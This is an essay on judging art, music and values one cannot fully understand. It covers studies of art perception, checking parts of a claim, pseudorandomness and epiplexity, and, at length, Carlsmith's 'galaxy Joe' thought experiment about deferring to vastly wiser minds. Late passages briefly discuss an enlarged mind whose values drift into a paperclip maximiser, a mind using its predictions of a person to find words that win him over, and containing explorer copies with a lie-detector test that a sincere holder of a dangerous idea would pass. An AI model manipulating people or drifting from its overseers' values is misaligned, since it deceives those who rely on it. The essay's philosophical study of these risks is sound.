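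Even a title can make an image seem more profound. Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder*, showed 142 abstract images to 200 students. An assistant had made the images with semi-random drawing programs. About half the images each student saw had a title that a computer had assembled from words common in the art world. The students rated images with these titles 2.60 out of 5 for profundity, compared with 2.31 for images without titles. In another experiment, dull titles such as "Canvas 8" did not make images seem more profound.

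The effect may matter little when people have more information to judge by. In a field study, Borkowska (2024) found that descriptions of paintings explained less than 1% of the variation in people's ratings of quality or in the prices they suggested. Differences between paintings, artists and participants, together with whether a painting had a title, explained about half of the variation in liking and over 80% in pricing.

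### What untrained people can see

Gallery visitors often complain that a child could have painted the abstract pictures. Angelina Hawley-Dolan says in The Psychologist's *Big Picture* (2011) that this intrigued her because nobody confuses children's stories with the work of established writers. In *Seeing the mind behind the art* (2011), she and Ellen Winner tested whether people really confuse children's paintings with those of abstract artists.

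Researchers paired 30 paintings by artists such as Hans Hofmann and Willem de Kooning with pictures by young children, chimpanzees and elephants. The two pictures in each pair had similar colours and brushwork, according to The Painter's Keys. Students, some of whom were studying art, said which picture in each pair they liked more and which they thought was the better work. Some pairs had no labels, some had correct labels, and some had swapped labels, so that an elephant's picture, for example, was labelled as an artist's.

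The students chose the artists' paintings more often than chance would predict, even when the labels were wrong. Hawley-Dolan and Winner told the Huffington Post (2011) that people who chose a Rothko said it looked intentional and planned, while people who chose a picture by a child or an animal said they liked the colours or the brushstrokes.

A later paper, *Distinguishing between Abstract Art by Artists vs. Children and Animals* (Shamir, Nissel and Winner, 2016), reports that people make this distinction with about 64% accuracy. A computer program that analysed the same images reached about 68%, which suggests that the paintings differ visibly and that people are not just guessing what experts would approve of.

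At 64% accuracy, people are still wrong more than a third of the time. If 25 people judged a pair and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right more than nine times in ten. But some pictures probably mislead nearly everyone, and asking more people wouldn't help with those. The experiment also tested whether people could detect planning, but a carefully planned painting can still be dull.

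Another way to test a work is to keep looking at it, but people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In 2003 James Cutting briefly showed psychology students some Impressionist paintings, with lesser-known ones appearing four times as often as famous ones. The students then preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than other people did. Cutting concluded that exposure helps to explain why some paintings become and stay famous. If exposure fully explained why tastes change, a man who came to love raga after a year of lessons would have learned very little about raga.

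Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, describe an experiment that varied how often people saw landscapes by two painters. One was Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages, whose paintings they expected to be bad and whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". The other was the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. After more exposure, people liked Kinkade's paintings less and Millais's more, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*.

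The experiment compared only two painters, and the researchers had decided beforehand which of them was bad. Perhaps people tire quickly of paintings of glowing cottages, whatever their quality. But the man could try a similar experiment by listening equally often to a recording by a master and one by a mediocre student, without knowing which is which. If he came to like one more and the other less, exposure alone couldn't explain the difference.

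### Checking the parts

In January 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras. It contained pages of formulas and hardly any proofs. Hardy recognised some of the results and proved others with more difficulty than he expected. A few baffled him completely. He later said these must be true, because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them".

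Hardy used the results he could check as evidence about the ones he couldn't. To see how such evidence adds up, suppose that among people who send strange formulas to mathematicians, there is one genius for every 99 cranks. A difficult result has a 0.95 probability of being correct if a genius sent it, and 0.3 if a crank did. A mathematician checks five such results from one letter, and all five are correct.

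Each check the writer passes multiplies the odds that they are a genius by 0.95/0.3, or about 3.17. Passing five multiplies the odds by about 318, raising them from 1:99 to about 3.2:1, a probability of 76%. Of 100 geniuses and 9,900 cranks, about 77 geniuses and 24 cranks would pass all five checks.

She still can't be sure of the results she hasn't checked. The next one has a probability of about 80% of being correct, allowing for both the chance that the writer is a crank and the mistakes that a genius would make. The conclusion is also sensitive to what she checked and what she found:

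| What she finds | Probability that the writer is a genius |
|---|---|
| Five difficult results, all correct | 76% |
| Five difficult results, one of them wrong | 7% |
| Five easy results, all correct (cranks get 90% right) | 1.3% |
| Five versions of a single difficult result, all correct | 3% |

The method fails if the writer controls which results the mathematician sees. A crank with 50 formulas will have about 15 correct ones, and if he can find out which they are, he can send only those. He could also copy five theorems from an obscure journal. In either case a crank would be as likely as a genius to pass, so the probability that the writer is a genius would stay at about 1%. The mathematician should therefore choose which results to check herself, preferably at random. She can't do this perfectly, because some results are beyond her, and an ingenious crank might put all his nonsense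 among those.

It also fails if the parts she can check have little to do with the rest. A man might do long sums accurately and still have absurd opinions about the cosmos, and checking his sums wouldn't help her judge those opinions. Success in one part is evidence about another only if the same skill or method produced both. Ramanujan's letter illustrates this too. He claimed to have found remarkably exact formulas for counting prime numbers, but they turned out to be wrong. He was gifted at finding other kinds of formula, but the primes required methods he had not yet learned.

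The man in the raga class can check some parts of a performance. Much North Indian music uses a cycle of sixteen beats. The soloist and the drummer may seem to play independently for a while, then arrive together on the first beat of a cycle. The man can count the beats and see whether this happens. If the soloist's phrases ended on random beats, three in a row would end on the first beat only once in 4,096 attempts, so counting could quickly convince him that the musicians are not wandering aimlessly. But his friend may mostly love the way the singer approaches a single note, and skill at timing is only weak evidence about that.

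### Rules that look like noise

If the man counted and found no pattern, he couldn't conclude that there was none. An extreme example from cryptography is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret number, called a seed, into a much longer sequence of digits. A simple method is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. Anyone who has the seed can reproduce the whole sequence, but to anyone else it looks random.

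A sequence counts as pseudorandom only if no efficient test can distinguish it from a truly random one with more than a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Equivalently, no efficient method can guess the next digit noticeably better than chance. Generators of such sequences exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most cryptographers believe they do, and modern cryptography relies on it.

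Suppose a generator stretches a seed of 256 binary digits into a million digits. A short program and the seed are enough to describe them all, yet someone without the seed could study the digits for centuries and find no pattern. Davidson argued that we could have no evidence of thought in an activity we couldn't interpret at all. The generator is a precise case in which a simple rule exists but leaves no evidence that a limited observer could use.

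More time to search for a short rule behind a sequence would not settle every case. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved that any given system of axioms has a limit beyond which it can't prove that a particular sequence lacks a short rule, even though nearly all long sequences do lack one. Someone who finds a short rule can prove it exists by producing it, but when a search of a long sequence finds nothing, there is generally no way to prove that there was nothing to find.

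This is a reason to be careful about calling something nonsense, but not to expect noise to have a hidden meaning. Cryptographers design generators to hide their rules, whereas most artists and scientists want somebody to understand their work. An insider can also easily show an outsider that there is a rule. If she has the generator's seed, she can predict the next hundred binary digits, which she would have almost no chance of guessing. The outsider will then know that she has a method, even if he has no idea what it is. A guru who claims to see an order that others miss could often take a similar test, and his refusal to try would count against him.

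### What a limited learner can pick up

A person studying something obscure can also ask whether she is getting any better at it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made this idea precise in a theory of curiosity that he began developing around 1990. He measures how many bits, or binary digits, a learner needs to record what she has observed. If she can predict part of it, she needs fewer bits, because she has to record only what surprised her. Her learning progress is the saving she makes when her understanding improves:

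progress = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Suppose a listener would need 1,000 bits to record a piece of music. If she notices that one theme keeps returning in different forms, she may need only 800 bits for the same piece, so her progress is 200 bits. A recording of static takes 1,000 bits however long she studies it, and a single repeated note may take 10 bits from the start, so she makes no progress with either. Schmidhuber thinks this is why both bore us, and that we find things interesting while we are still discovering regularities in them.

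The measure has to include whatever the learner memorises. Otherwise, a learner who knew the static by heart would seem to have made enormous progress. A simple safeguard is to test the learner on a new recording of the same kind, where the memorised static would not help.

Progress is good evidence that there is something to learn, but a lack of progress is weaker evidence that there isn't. The listener may need a year of training before she notices the first regularity, and someone without the seed of a pseudorandom generator will never get better at predicting its output. She can get better evidence by watching other beginners. If many of them eventually learn to predict things they couldn't before, her own slow start is less discouraging.

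Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a related measure of how much structure there is for a limited observer to find. They imagine choosing a program P to model some data X, when the program may run only for a certain time. The best program is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the data's epiplexity and treat the second as randomness, at least for an observer with that much time.

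A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity. The best program for them treats every sequence as equally likely, so it takes very few bits to write, but the tosses still take a million bits to record. The sequence 010101… also has very little epiplexity, because a short program predicts nearly all of it. Data have high epiplexity when the best program is long because it captures many different regularities, as it might be for a large collection of novels.

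Finzi and colleagues prove that, for efficient observers, pseudorandom output has almost no epiplexity and nearly as much randomness as true noise. A measure for observers with unlimited time would reflect the short rule behind the output. Epiplexity measures what a limited observer could learn, which is more useful to somebody deciding what to study.

Finding the best program is usually impossible, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how much worse the network predicts during training than it does at the end. For example, suppose a network reads binary digits in blocks of 1,000 and needs 1 bit per digit for the first block, then 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and finally 0.5, where it stays. The excesses over the final level add up to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.5 bits per digit, and each block has 1,000 digits, so the estimate is 1,500 bits.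 For coin tosses, the network would start and finish at 1 bit per digit, so the estimate would be zero.

Observers with limited time can sometimes find more structure in data than the rule that produced it contains. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited time could just apply the rules, but one who can't may instead learn about the recurring shapes that move across the grid or collide, which take much longer to describe than the rules. Something similar may be true of chess, where a beginner can learn the rules in an afternoon but may study strategy for life.

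However, structure is different from value. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. Nor does it measure whether anyone should care about the structure. The tax code of a government that robs its subjects could have as much structure as a symphony. A student of astrology can get steadily better at predicting what other astrologers will say about Saturn. Some very good things, such as relief from toothache, have little structure. If the man learns to follow a raga, he will know that his friend was not praising noise, but he may still prefer to listen to something else.

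### Checking without understanding

Mathematicians can now confirm a result that nobody has yet understood. A proof checker, such as the program Lean, tests whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, anyone can rely on the result without following the argument, as long as the checker works correctly and the formal statement means what people think it means.

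In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-produced, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof that month, after the computer check. Computer checkers can also find mistakes that human readers have missed. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how the company Axiom Math produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

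A similar checker for value would need a statement that people understand, premises they accept, and rules for deriving the statement from those premises. Logic can provide the rules. For example, a checker could confirm that Cindy's average utilitarianism favours adding people in agony to some worlds. But it couldn't settle whether she should give up the principle or accept the implication, because that depends on which premises about value are correct.

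Someone who thinks ideal reflection makes things valuable might hope to check whether the reflection was done well. A program could follow a person's reasoning and flag every false belief and invalid step. But it would find no such errors in the altruist's novel, so it would not flag her becoming an egoist. To assess that change, its designers would have to specify which changes of mind are improvements, and people disagree about that as much as they disagree about value.

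Even in mathematics, a checker confirms only that a theorem is true. Lean will accept a proof that 20,000,003 plus 5 is 20,000,008 as readily as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and mathematicians still have to decide which is worth their time. But with a checker, they can spend a year trying to understand a strange proof without the risk of discovering at the end that it was wrong. The man considering another year of raga has no comparable assurance. He can count the beats, listen to the two recordings and test whether his friend notices a shuffled performance. These checks could rule out that the music is noise, but he will still have to listen to it to find out whether he cares for it.

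## How far to defer to wiser minds one cannot follow

The man in the raga class can at least judge with his own ears, but they would not help if his adviser recommended something no human mind could take in. He would then have to decide whether to defer, which means letting another mind's judgement settle or shift his own without seeing the reasons for it.

Nearly every theory of ideal reflection gives the idealised self full information, and philosophers often treat that self as a modest improvement on an ordinary person. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith thinks that a mind able to hold so much information would be more like a god. As an extreme case, he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with an optimally efficient brain the size of a galaxy.

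Galaxy Joe shows the ordinary Joe his ideal world. Complicated patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines that seem, in some strange sense, to be flowing. The machines are computing something Joe has no concept for, which Carlsmith labels IGJC #4 ("incomprehensible galaxy Joe concept"). Galaxy Joe admits he can't explain its appeal, but says warily that it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no.

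Joe can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see for himself what is good about the puppies. But when he starts to favour them, galaxy Joe tells him gravely that this would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity".

Joe knows he would agree with Galaxy Joe if he went through the same enlargement. That doesn't settle whether he should defer, because he doesn't know whether he should trust the enlargement. Galaxy Joe may be seeing something precious that Joe can't see, or he may have turned into an alien whose preferences have nothing to do with Joe. Carlsmith asks whether there is any answer as to which of these has happened.

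### Our questions and theirs

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of deferring to wiser minds. He imagines that people have learned to copy human minds onto computers and enlarge them until each fills a fifty-storey warehouse. Ten million of these minds then spend a thousand years trying to understand everything that anyone has ever tried to understand, including literature, economics and physics.

Deference is concrete when we trust wiser minds to give better answers to our own questions. They would know how a minimum wage affects unemployment and which drugs work against which cancers. They might also know whether Cindy was right to give up average utilitarianism. Deference is sublime when we trust them on questions we cannot ask because we lack the concepts. Carlsmith compares our position to that of mice, which don't understand dark matter and don't know that they don't understand it.

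Wiser minds might also drop some of our questions. Carlsmith suggests that people in 1500 would have expected us to have worked out the best techniques for exorcism. He thinks many present questions in philosophy, perhaps including those about consciousness, may be dropped too. But he doesn't expect everything we believe to be overturned. We know far more about rocks than cave-dwellers did, and we still find the idea of a rock useful.

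Carlsmith (2021) draws a similar contrast in *Actually possible* between concrete visions of Utopia, which tend to resemble a slightly improved present, and sublime ones, which can be too vague to move anybody.

In asking about consciousness, Joe wants a concrete answer he can defer to, but the reply hints that his question may be a poor one. Suppose a priest in 1500 could ask a modern doctor whether her pills had driven the demon out of a man with epilepsy. The best short answer would be no, since there was never a demon, but the priest would be wrong to conclude that the pills had failed. Galaxy Joe's "no" may mislead Joe in the same way. The priest could see that the man's fits had stopped, but Joe has nothing comparable to look at.

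### Qualified judges

Philosophers have long asked whose verdict should count when some people can appreciate more than others. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill left the ranking of two pleasures to people who know both. He said that if a fool disagrees with Socrates about which life is better, it is because the fool knows only his own side of the question. Mill's test seems to favour galaxy Joe over Joe, because galaxy Joe remembers liking puppies, while Joe knows nothing about IGJC #4.

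Mill realised that some people who have known the higher pleasures later choose the lower. He answered that they have usually lost the capacity for the higher ones first, so they are no longer choosing between two things they can enjoy. Galaxy Joe may have lost a capacity too. If he remembers liking puppies but can no longer feel why, he is hardly a better judge than Joe.

Carlsmith's essay contains another case, suggested by Carl Shulman, that is difficult for Mill. People regularly come to regard bliss as the highest good after spending time in machines that produce it, because the machines send such strong reward signals to their brains. These people have experienced life both inside and outside the machines. Their verdict may reflect how good bliss is or only the effect of the reward signals, and asking more people who have tried both would not tell us which.

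David Hume demanded more of his judges in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that his true critics combine good sense and delicate feeling with practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. Their joint verdict is the standard of taste. Few people qualify, so Hume looks for agreement among such critics over long periods and in different cultures. He also remarked that nobody could argue a man with no ear for Italian music out of thinking a Scottish tune better. The man who is bored by raga may likewise lack the ear for it.

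Some commentators say that Hume argues in a circle by defining the best works as those that true critics endorse, and true critics as those who endorse the best works. Others reply that we can identify the critics by their five qualities. But we would still have to judge whether a critic's feelings were delicate and his comparisons good. Joe can't judge this about a mind that compares things he has never conceived of.

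Hume also thought that some disagreements between good critics are blameless, because they come from temperament or from the customs of a time and place. Tastes also change with age, so a critic who loves Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty need not have been mistaken at twenty. Joe's preference for puppies might be blameless in this way, although galaxy Joe doesn't think so.

In a 2002 paper on Hume, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why people who are not ideal critics should care what ideal critics enjoy. A man who is happy with Scottish tunes might see no reason to. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (2010) sets out Levinson's answer, which appeals to the man's own interests. Some works, such as *Hamlet* and Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, have pleased many different people. Critics who fully appreciate these masterworks are likely to be good guides to other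 works that could reward us. We can expect more aesthetic pleasure from following their advice than from relying on our present taste.

Jeffrey Wieand, who responded to Levinson in *Hume's Real Problem* (2003), doubts that people can change their taste very much. He thinks the critics' verdicts are mainly useful for learning whether our taste is good or bad. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste* sides with Levinson, and uses colour vision to explain why a finer sense is not enough to make someone a useful guide. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor, but some women have four and can distinguish more colours. A wall that looks evenly painted to the rest of us may look to them like a patchwork of clashing shades, which makes them worse at predicting which walls we will like.

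Galaxy Joe could do part of what Levinson asks of a critic. He might explain Beethoven's Fifth better than anyone and recommend some quartets that Joe comes to love. Joe would then have good reason to try the next one Galaxy Joe recommends. But Joe can't enjoy IGJC #4 without becoming someone very different, and creating a world that contains it wouldn't let him experience it. If IGJC #4 really isn't conscious, it won't enjoy anything either, whereas the puppies will. Levinson's answer therefore gives Joe no reason to give up the puppies.

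It may not even give Joe a reason to become more discerning. In *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, van der Berg reports James Shelley's objection that if the point of art is pleasure, people who adore mediocre works are doing well, and true critics are missing pleasures that everyone else enjoys. The survey also describes Matthew Kieran's objection that ordinary people can't know what ideal critics would recommend, because the critics' sensibilities are too delicate. Joe doesn't have this problem, because galaxy Joe has told him what he recommends, but he still can't tell whether the recommendation suits someone like him.

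Joe might also refuse because he loves puppies. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) discusses Levinson's worry that people who perfected their taste would all have the same preferences and lose their individuality. Levinson replied that they could still choose differently among equally great works. Riggle doubts that individuality is the real issue. *On the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2015) offers a different explanation of what is troubling about perfect taste, using the example of Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead but is rather indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic called Oscar promises Oliver access to all the aesthetic value in the world if he perfects his sensibility. Oliver is tempted, but he fears losing his connection to the music and books that matter most to him.

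Riggle thinks this is a good reason to hesitate, and one that comes from aesthetic value itself. He quotes the American painter Charles Burchfield, who wrote that the countryside around his home was all the beauty he wished for and that he did not envy the Italians their skies. This reply is more convincing from Burchfield than it would be from Joe, because Burchfield was deciding how to spend his own time, while Joe is deciding what an entire world will contain.

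### Grounds for trust

Suppose galaxy Joe has predicted every earthquake for a century. If he told Joe that the puppies would really be robots that felt nothing, like Alfred's, Joe should believe him and lose interest in them. Joe would be deferring about a fact while relying on a concern he already has.

The case for IGJC #4 doesn't rest on such a fact. A galaxy-sized mind that cared only about paperclips could predict earthquakes just as well. Suppose Joe starts out thinking galaxy Joe is equally likely to have kept or lost Joe's deepest concerns. If both minds would have made the same predictions, Joe should still think the two equally likely after seeing that the predictions were accurate.

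Hume tells a story about two men who taste wine from the same barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. The key proves that both men have sensitive palates, but it doesn't show that a drinker who can't taste leather would be better off with another wine.

Advice that Joe has taken and come to appreciate would be better evidence about values, much as people in other fields judge obscure work by testing the parts they can check. But this holds only if the same concerns lie behind the advice he can't understand. A very accurate record of predicting Joe's reactions might also be a reason for caution, because a mind that can predict them exactly also knows which words would win him over.

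Joe might trust galaxy Joe because they share a past. People often trust their older selves for this reason. A man of fifty usually remembers what he wanted at twenty, still loves some of the same people, and can explain most of his changes of mind in words he would have understood then. These links weaken as a mind grows less like the original. A few decades of human memories would take up a tiny part of a galaxy-sized brain, and Carlsmith wonders whether galaxy Joe might amount to a paperclip maximiser "for all his humble roots in my own psychology".

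One reader, commenting on *On the limits of idealized values*, would trust a wiser self over his present one as long as it stayed within the bounds of human evolution, but would expect it to go wrong outside them. He cites the writer R. Scott Bakker, who argues that the rough cues people use to read minds work only while those minds stay much the same. When a friend speaks gravely and admits that he can't explain himself, we take this as a sign of sincerity, but Joe doesn't know what the same behaviour would indicate in galaxy Joe.

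Joe could ask many galaxy Joes. If they had grown from him by different routes and all recommended IGJC #4, their agreement would carry more weight than one galaxy Joe's recommendation. But Carlsmith mentions the possibility of an idea that takes over every Joe on the way to full information, whatever he does to avoid it. The galaxy Joes would then agree because the same idea had taken over all of them.

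A more cautious approach is to enlarge the mind gradually. In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano suggests taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". The early steps would address the most obvious problems, such as the danger of extinction or a destructive conflict, and the people who emerged would be better placed to decide how to continue. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) had already set out a process in detail, as part of an attempt to specify a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it. Carlsmith agrees that it is reasonable to defer to selves who have taken such steps, including on how to continue idealising.

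Christiano thinks the method soon loses most of its value, because hard questions remain once people have fixed the obvious problems. He adds that most people have conflicting desires, and that even an easy early step can strengthen some of them and weaken others, just as an early reform in a group can determine who holds power afterwards.

Small risks also add up. If a process has 100 steps, and each has an independent 99% chance of being safe, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Having Joe approve each step before he takes it doesn't remove this problem, because if his values go wrong at step 40, he will use the wrong values to assess step 41.

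The prospects are much better if people can catch errors and reverse them. If they catch nine errors in ten, each step has only a 0.1% chance of leaving an error in place, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. But somebody who has not taken the step has to notice the error and still have the power to undo it. This gets harder as the process continues, because the people who stay behind understand less and less of what they are checking. Nine in ten might be realistic for the first few steps and far too high for the last.

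### The size of the claim

Carlsmith leaves expected value out of his story, but galaxy Joe could use it to argue his case. Suppose that the puppies are worth 1, and that the strange world is worth 1,000 if galaxy Joe is right about it and nothing if he is wrong. The strange world then has the higher expected value, and Joe should create it, if the probability that galaxy Joe is right is more than 0.1%. Few people could be confident enough of their own judgement to put the probability lower than that.

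If Joe still hesitated, galaxy Joe could say that the world was worth a million, and then even one-in-a-million trust would be enough. A paperclip maximiser could say the same about paperclips. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. Anyone can name a larger number, but that doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. Another enormous mind might tell Joe that IGJC #4 was worth minus a million, and he would have no way to choose between the two figures.

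The calculation also assumes that the strange world is worth nothing if galaxy Joe is wrong. Joe can't be sure of this, because something dreadful might be going on among the mirrors. If the world would be worth −1,000 in that case, he should create it only if

1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) > 1

which means that p has to be more than 50.05%. The trust he needs has risen from 0.1% to just over a half because of one assumption about a world he can't examine.

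The number 1,000 is also hard to interpret. Joe has some idea of what a thousand worlds of happy puppies would be like. But he can't place the thing galaxy Joe is comparing them with on any scale of his own, so the figure is only a more precise way of saying that galaxy Joe greatly prefers it to the puppies.

However, if Joe ignored every large claim he couldn't check, he would ignore the true ones as well. He could decide never to give a claim of size V a probability above 0.5/V. Its expected value could then never exceed 0.5, so he would always choose the puppies. But his only reason for lowering his trust at that rate would be that it favours the puppies.

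### The ghost civilization

Carlsmith himself likes to imagine a much more modest adviser. It is a ghostly version of him that can leave his body, travel anywhere in space and time, and watch how events would have gone if he had acted differently. It has unlimited patience but isn't much cleverer than he is, and it can't understand anything his own brain couldn't. He says he trusts it more because it is so ordinary, and he would be inclined to listen if it told him not to do something.

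He then lets the ghost copy itself, use any technology, and meet any person who has lived or could have lived. It can try out changes to its own mind while a crowd of copies watches in case something goes wrong. In time the ghosts may build a civilization, or a galaxy brain, and report back on what they value.

At first, Carlsmith is strongly inclined to defer to these wiser minds. As they become stranger, he still wishes them well, but he begins to lose confidence in their values. Eventually he is no longer sure that it makes sense to ask whether they have gone wrong. He could decide to put their values above his own, but he thinks this would be closer to creating his values than to discovering them.

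A simple model shows why trust might rise and then fall. Suppose that each enlargement of the ghosts' minds makes their advice worth 1 more to Carlsmith, but has a 10% chance of cutting them off from his concerns, after which their advice is worth nothing to him. The expected value of their advice is 5 × 0.9⁵, or about 3.0, after five enlargements, about 3.5 after ten, and only about 1.3 after thirty. In this model he should consult ghosts who are well ahead of him but not the most advanced ones. This result depends on the advice improving by a fixed amount each time. If its value doubled with each enlargement, the expected value would keep rising. By galaxy Joe's arithmetic, he should then consult the most advanced ghosts, however unlikely they were to share his concerns.

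Carlsmith treats the ghosts, like his other idealised selves, as advisers he has to choose among. One reader objects that the way a person picks his advisers also depends on who he happens to be, so nobody makes this choice from outside himself. Carlsmith replies that he meant the ghosts to show that the problem changes once a person takes responsibility for the decision, and never meant them to solve such problems.

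Deferring completely to galaxy Joe would be reasonable if Joe had strong evidence that his concerns had survived the enlargement, but the story gives him none. He could instead refuse to act on any value he can't understand. That would protect the puppies, but if people had always done this, nobody would have sat through enough dull concerts to learn to like a new kind of music.

Or Joe could explore reversibly, for example by sending copies of himself to investigate IGJC #4 while he stayed unchanged and kept the final say. Another reader suggests locking the explorers in a secure room and reading their conclusions only if they all pass a lie-detector test when they deny having come across any dangerous idea. The test would catch a liar, but an explorer who had sincerely come to believe a dangerous idea would pass. And if Joe never changes, he may never understand even an honest report, so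 at some point he would have to trust the explorers or give up.

Joe could also create a small patch of the mirrors and a small field of puppies before committing to either. The puppies are a less safe starting point than they look, because once a whole world of them exists, he could make room for IGJC #4 only by getting rid of animals that are enjoying their lives. He could change his mind more easily if he left most of the space empty for a while, though the puppies he might have put there would miss out in the meantime.
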